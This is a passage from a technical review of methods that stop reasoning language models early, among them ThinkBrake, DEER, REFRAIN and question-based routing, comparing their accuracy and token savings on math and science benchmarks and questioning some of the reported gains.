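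For most models, τ is set to 0.1, so reasoning stops only when the end marker is at least 90% as likely as its best competitor. If the model gives "So" a probability of 0.40 and the end marker 0.37, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.08, which is below τ, and the reasoning stops. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the logarithm is 0.29 and the model continues. When the model always picks the most likely token, this rule is equivalent to adding a small fixed bonus to the end marker's score.

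Using the simple difference between the probabilities works much worse than using the logarithm. If the best other token has a probability of 0.02 and the stop marker has 0.001, the difference is only 0.019, even though the model is 20 times more likely to write that token than to stop. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 35.0% on AIME 2024 with the difference and 67.2% with the logarithm.

The table gives accuracy in percent without and with ThinkBrake, and the change in thinking tokens.

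| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.1 → 94.8 (−19%) | 95.3 → 96.6 (−20%) | 77.1 → 67.2 (−34%) | 76.2 → 62.8 (−33%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.0 → 95.0 (−15%) | 96.8 → 96.9 (−8%) | 71.7 → 77.9 (−7%) | 69.2 → 65.8 (−6%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0 → 96.5 (−9%) | 97.0 → 97.2 (−1%) | 75.8 → 77.1 (−6%) | 68.3 → 68.3 (−4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 92.7 → 92.4 (−25%) | 93.8 → 92.0 (−23%) | 49.5 → 45.2 (−25%) | 37.6 → 33.2 (−20%) |

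On GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy changed by less than two points in every case. On AIME, Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 10 and 13 points, and over 32 runs the confidence intervals with and without ThinkBrake are far apart. This contradicts Song and colleagues' claim, based on a separate set of competition problems, that ThinkBrake preserves accuracy at every level of difficulty.

The ThinkBrake paper argues that its rule did not stop too early on AIME. Of the 16 problems that the oracle solved and ThinkBrake failed, the rule stopped the model before the point where the oracle did on only 2. The paper concludes that the model had found the right answer and then moved away from it before the rule stopped it. But the model scored higher when it was left to finish, so on some problems later reasoning must have corrected a wrong answer. In the paper's own geometry example, ThinkBrake stopped the model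 while it was confidently wrong about where a circle crosses the sides of a triangle. When the model was allowed to continue, it soon noticed the mistake.

Song and colleagues suggest raising τ on easier tasks to save more tokens and keeping it low on harder ones, which is reasonable if the difficulty is known in advance. They also had more success training a model on ThinkBrake's shorter replies, using only the correct ones. The trained model needed no stopping rule. It scored 95.2% on GSM8K with 24% fewer tokens and 76.0% on AIME 2025 with 10% fewer, losing almost no accuracy on either test.

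DEER, a rule by Yang and colleagues, instead measures the model's confidence in its answer. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", DEER interrupts it, prompts it for a trial answer and stops the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. DEER's results vary greatly between studies. In tests by Song and colleagues, it left Qwen3-4B-Thinking's GSM8K score unchanged at 95.1%. In *Stop When Enough*, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), it lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 94.2% to 67.3%. The models differ, and the versions of DEER may too, but a threshold that is safe in one set-up can't be trusted in another without testing.

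### Stopping when the model repeats itself

Sun and colleagues propose a rule called REFRAIN that stops a model when it goes over old ground. All three of these conditions must hold:

- An earlier step has proposed an answer, with a phrase such as "the answer is".
- The current step contains a phrase of doubt or reflection, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "not sure".
- The current step closely resembles an earlier one in meaning.

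To test the third condition, REFRAIN uses a small language model to turn each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning. It measures how similar the new embedding is to each earlier one and stops the reasoning if the highest similarity reaches a threshold τ. In the bottle cap problem, "Wait, let me check: 7 + 7 = 14" would probably meet all three conditions. A new doubt in the house problem, such as whether the 150% applies to the repairs, is less similar to earlier steps, so the model could continue.

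The threshold changes as the program works through a set of questions. After each answer, REFRAIN calculates a reward,

R = confidence in the answer − λ × (length of the reply / average length)

where λ sets the cost of length. For the next question, it picks the threshold with the highest value of

average recent reward + C√(2 log t / n)

where n is how often it has recently used that threshold, t counts the recent questions and C is a constant. The second term favours thresholds that it has seldom tried.

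REFRAIN chooses the threshold from its results on earlier questions, although Sun and colleagues describe this as adapting to the difficulty of the problem. If the bottle-cap and house questions alternated, it couldn't choose the threshold based on which one was next. The reward also uses the model's confidence, so a threshold that produces confident wrong answers gets a high reward.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
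|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.2 → 94.5 (−36%) | 83.1 → 84.0 (−54%) | 91.4 → 91.2 (−39%) | 53.5 → 60.1 (−22%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.7 → 94.4 (−45%) | 83.0 → 81.7 (−44%) | 80.8 → 84.2 (−36%) | 34.9 → 41.9 (−33%) |

REFRAIN shortened the reasoning considerably in every test, and its largest loss of accuracy was 1.2 points. Neither hard set shows the collapse in accuracy that occurred when the rule was to wait for ten matching answers. This may be because REFRAIN doesn't stop a model that is still making new points, however long its answer has stayed the same.

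REFRAIN's accuracy gains are less convincing. When Sun and colleagues reworded the prompt in two ways, Qwen3-8B scored 61.1% and 59.6% on GPQA without a stopping rule, and REFRAIN did not improve either score. The original gain of 6.6 points therefore came from an unusually low starting score. With the reworded prompts, REFRAIN still shortened the reasoning by roughly a quarter.

GPT-OSS-20B's baseline scores are also suspiciously low. It got 34.9% on GPQA Diamond and 80.8% on MATH-500 here, but 65.4% and 93.6% in Guan and colleagues' tests. REFRAIN forces a final answer in a set format after it stops the reasoning, so some of its gain could come from answers that the scoring program would otherwise have missed.

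The adaptive threshold seems useful. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 91.2% with it and 88.4% with randomly chosen thresholds, which also used slightly more tokens. With a fixed limit of 3,072 thinking tokens per problem, the model scored 84.2%, and its total output was only 12% below REFRAIN's.

### Deciding before the reasoning starts

A program can also decide from the question alone whether the model should reason at all. ThinkSwitcher, for example, predicts the model's accuracy with and without thinking, and switches thinking on if the difference is large enough. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), by Tan, He and colleagues, describes this choice as a harder form of early exit. The program has no reasoning to inspect, so it has less information than the other rules use.

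Skipping the reasoning barely lowers the score on some tests but lowers it sharply on others. When Song and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Thinking end its thinking immediately, its score went from 94.3% to 94.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 95.1% to 92.6% on GSM8K. On MATH-500 it fell from 95.3% to 56.4%, and on AIME 2024 from 77.1% to 3.3%. The model can still write some working in the answer itself, which may be why it did so well on GSM8K.

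Guan and colleagues calculated how well three kinds of rule could do on their four benchmarks if each made perfect choices. A routing rule chooses between no thinking and full thinking for each question. A budget rule sets a token limit for each question in advance. An early-exit rule can stop each chain of thought at a different point. Full thinking gave the correct answer 72.3% of the time.

| Kind of rule | Share of tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
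|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Budget | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | about 81% |

With perfect information, an early-exit rule can never do worse than a budget, and a budget can never do worse than routing. This follows from their definitions, because an early-exit rule can stop wherever a budget would, and a budget of zero or unlimited length gives the same result as routing.

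Chance also inflates the early-exit figures. Routing compares only two options, each measured on 256 answers (16 chains with 16 answers each). Early exit picks the best of many cuts in each chain, and each cut is measured on only 16 answers. Some of the 81% must come from cuts that scored well only by chance.

Early exit can stop at a different point in each attempt at the same question, which is its one advantage over a decision based only on the question. This matters if the right stopping point changes from one attempt to the next. Two chains of thought by the same model on the same question differed by 20 percentage points on average in their overthinking ratios, though some of that difference is noise.

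Guan and colleagues also tested one published method of each kind, with ThinkBrake representing early exit. All three did worse than a perfect rule of the same kind, as expected, since a real method has no access to the correct answers. One method of each kind is too few to show which kind works best in practice. The study's token counts also leave out the computation needed to run the rules.

### What each rule needs access to

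Many commercial models hide their reasoning, which rules out most of these methods. BloomWise, Progressive-Hint Prompting and Socratic Questioning work through prompting alone, with Socratic Questioning relying on the model's stated confidence. All three compare or rate finished answers, so they save extra calls but can't shorten the reasoning within a call.

The other rules need more control over the model:

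| Rule | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Ten matching answers | Interrupting the reasoning and forcing an answer |
| ThinkBrake | Probabilities of the next token, and adding the end marker |
| REFRAIN | Reading and interrupting the reasoning, and probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Learn-to-Stop | The model's internal activity, and sample questions for training |

A user who can change only the prompt can still ask for brevity, as Liu and Wang did with a 100-word limit. On GSM8K, the request didn't shorten the DeepSeek model's already brief reasoning, though accuracy rose by 4 points. On AIME 2024, the reasoning became 43% shorter and the model solved four fewer of the 30 problems. Its AIME replies still averaged 4,869 tokens, far over the limit.
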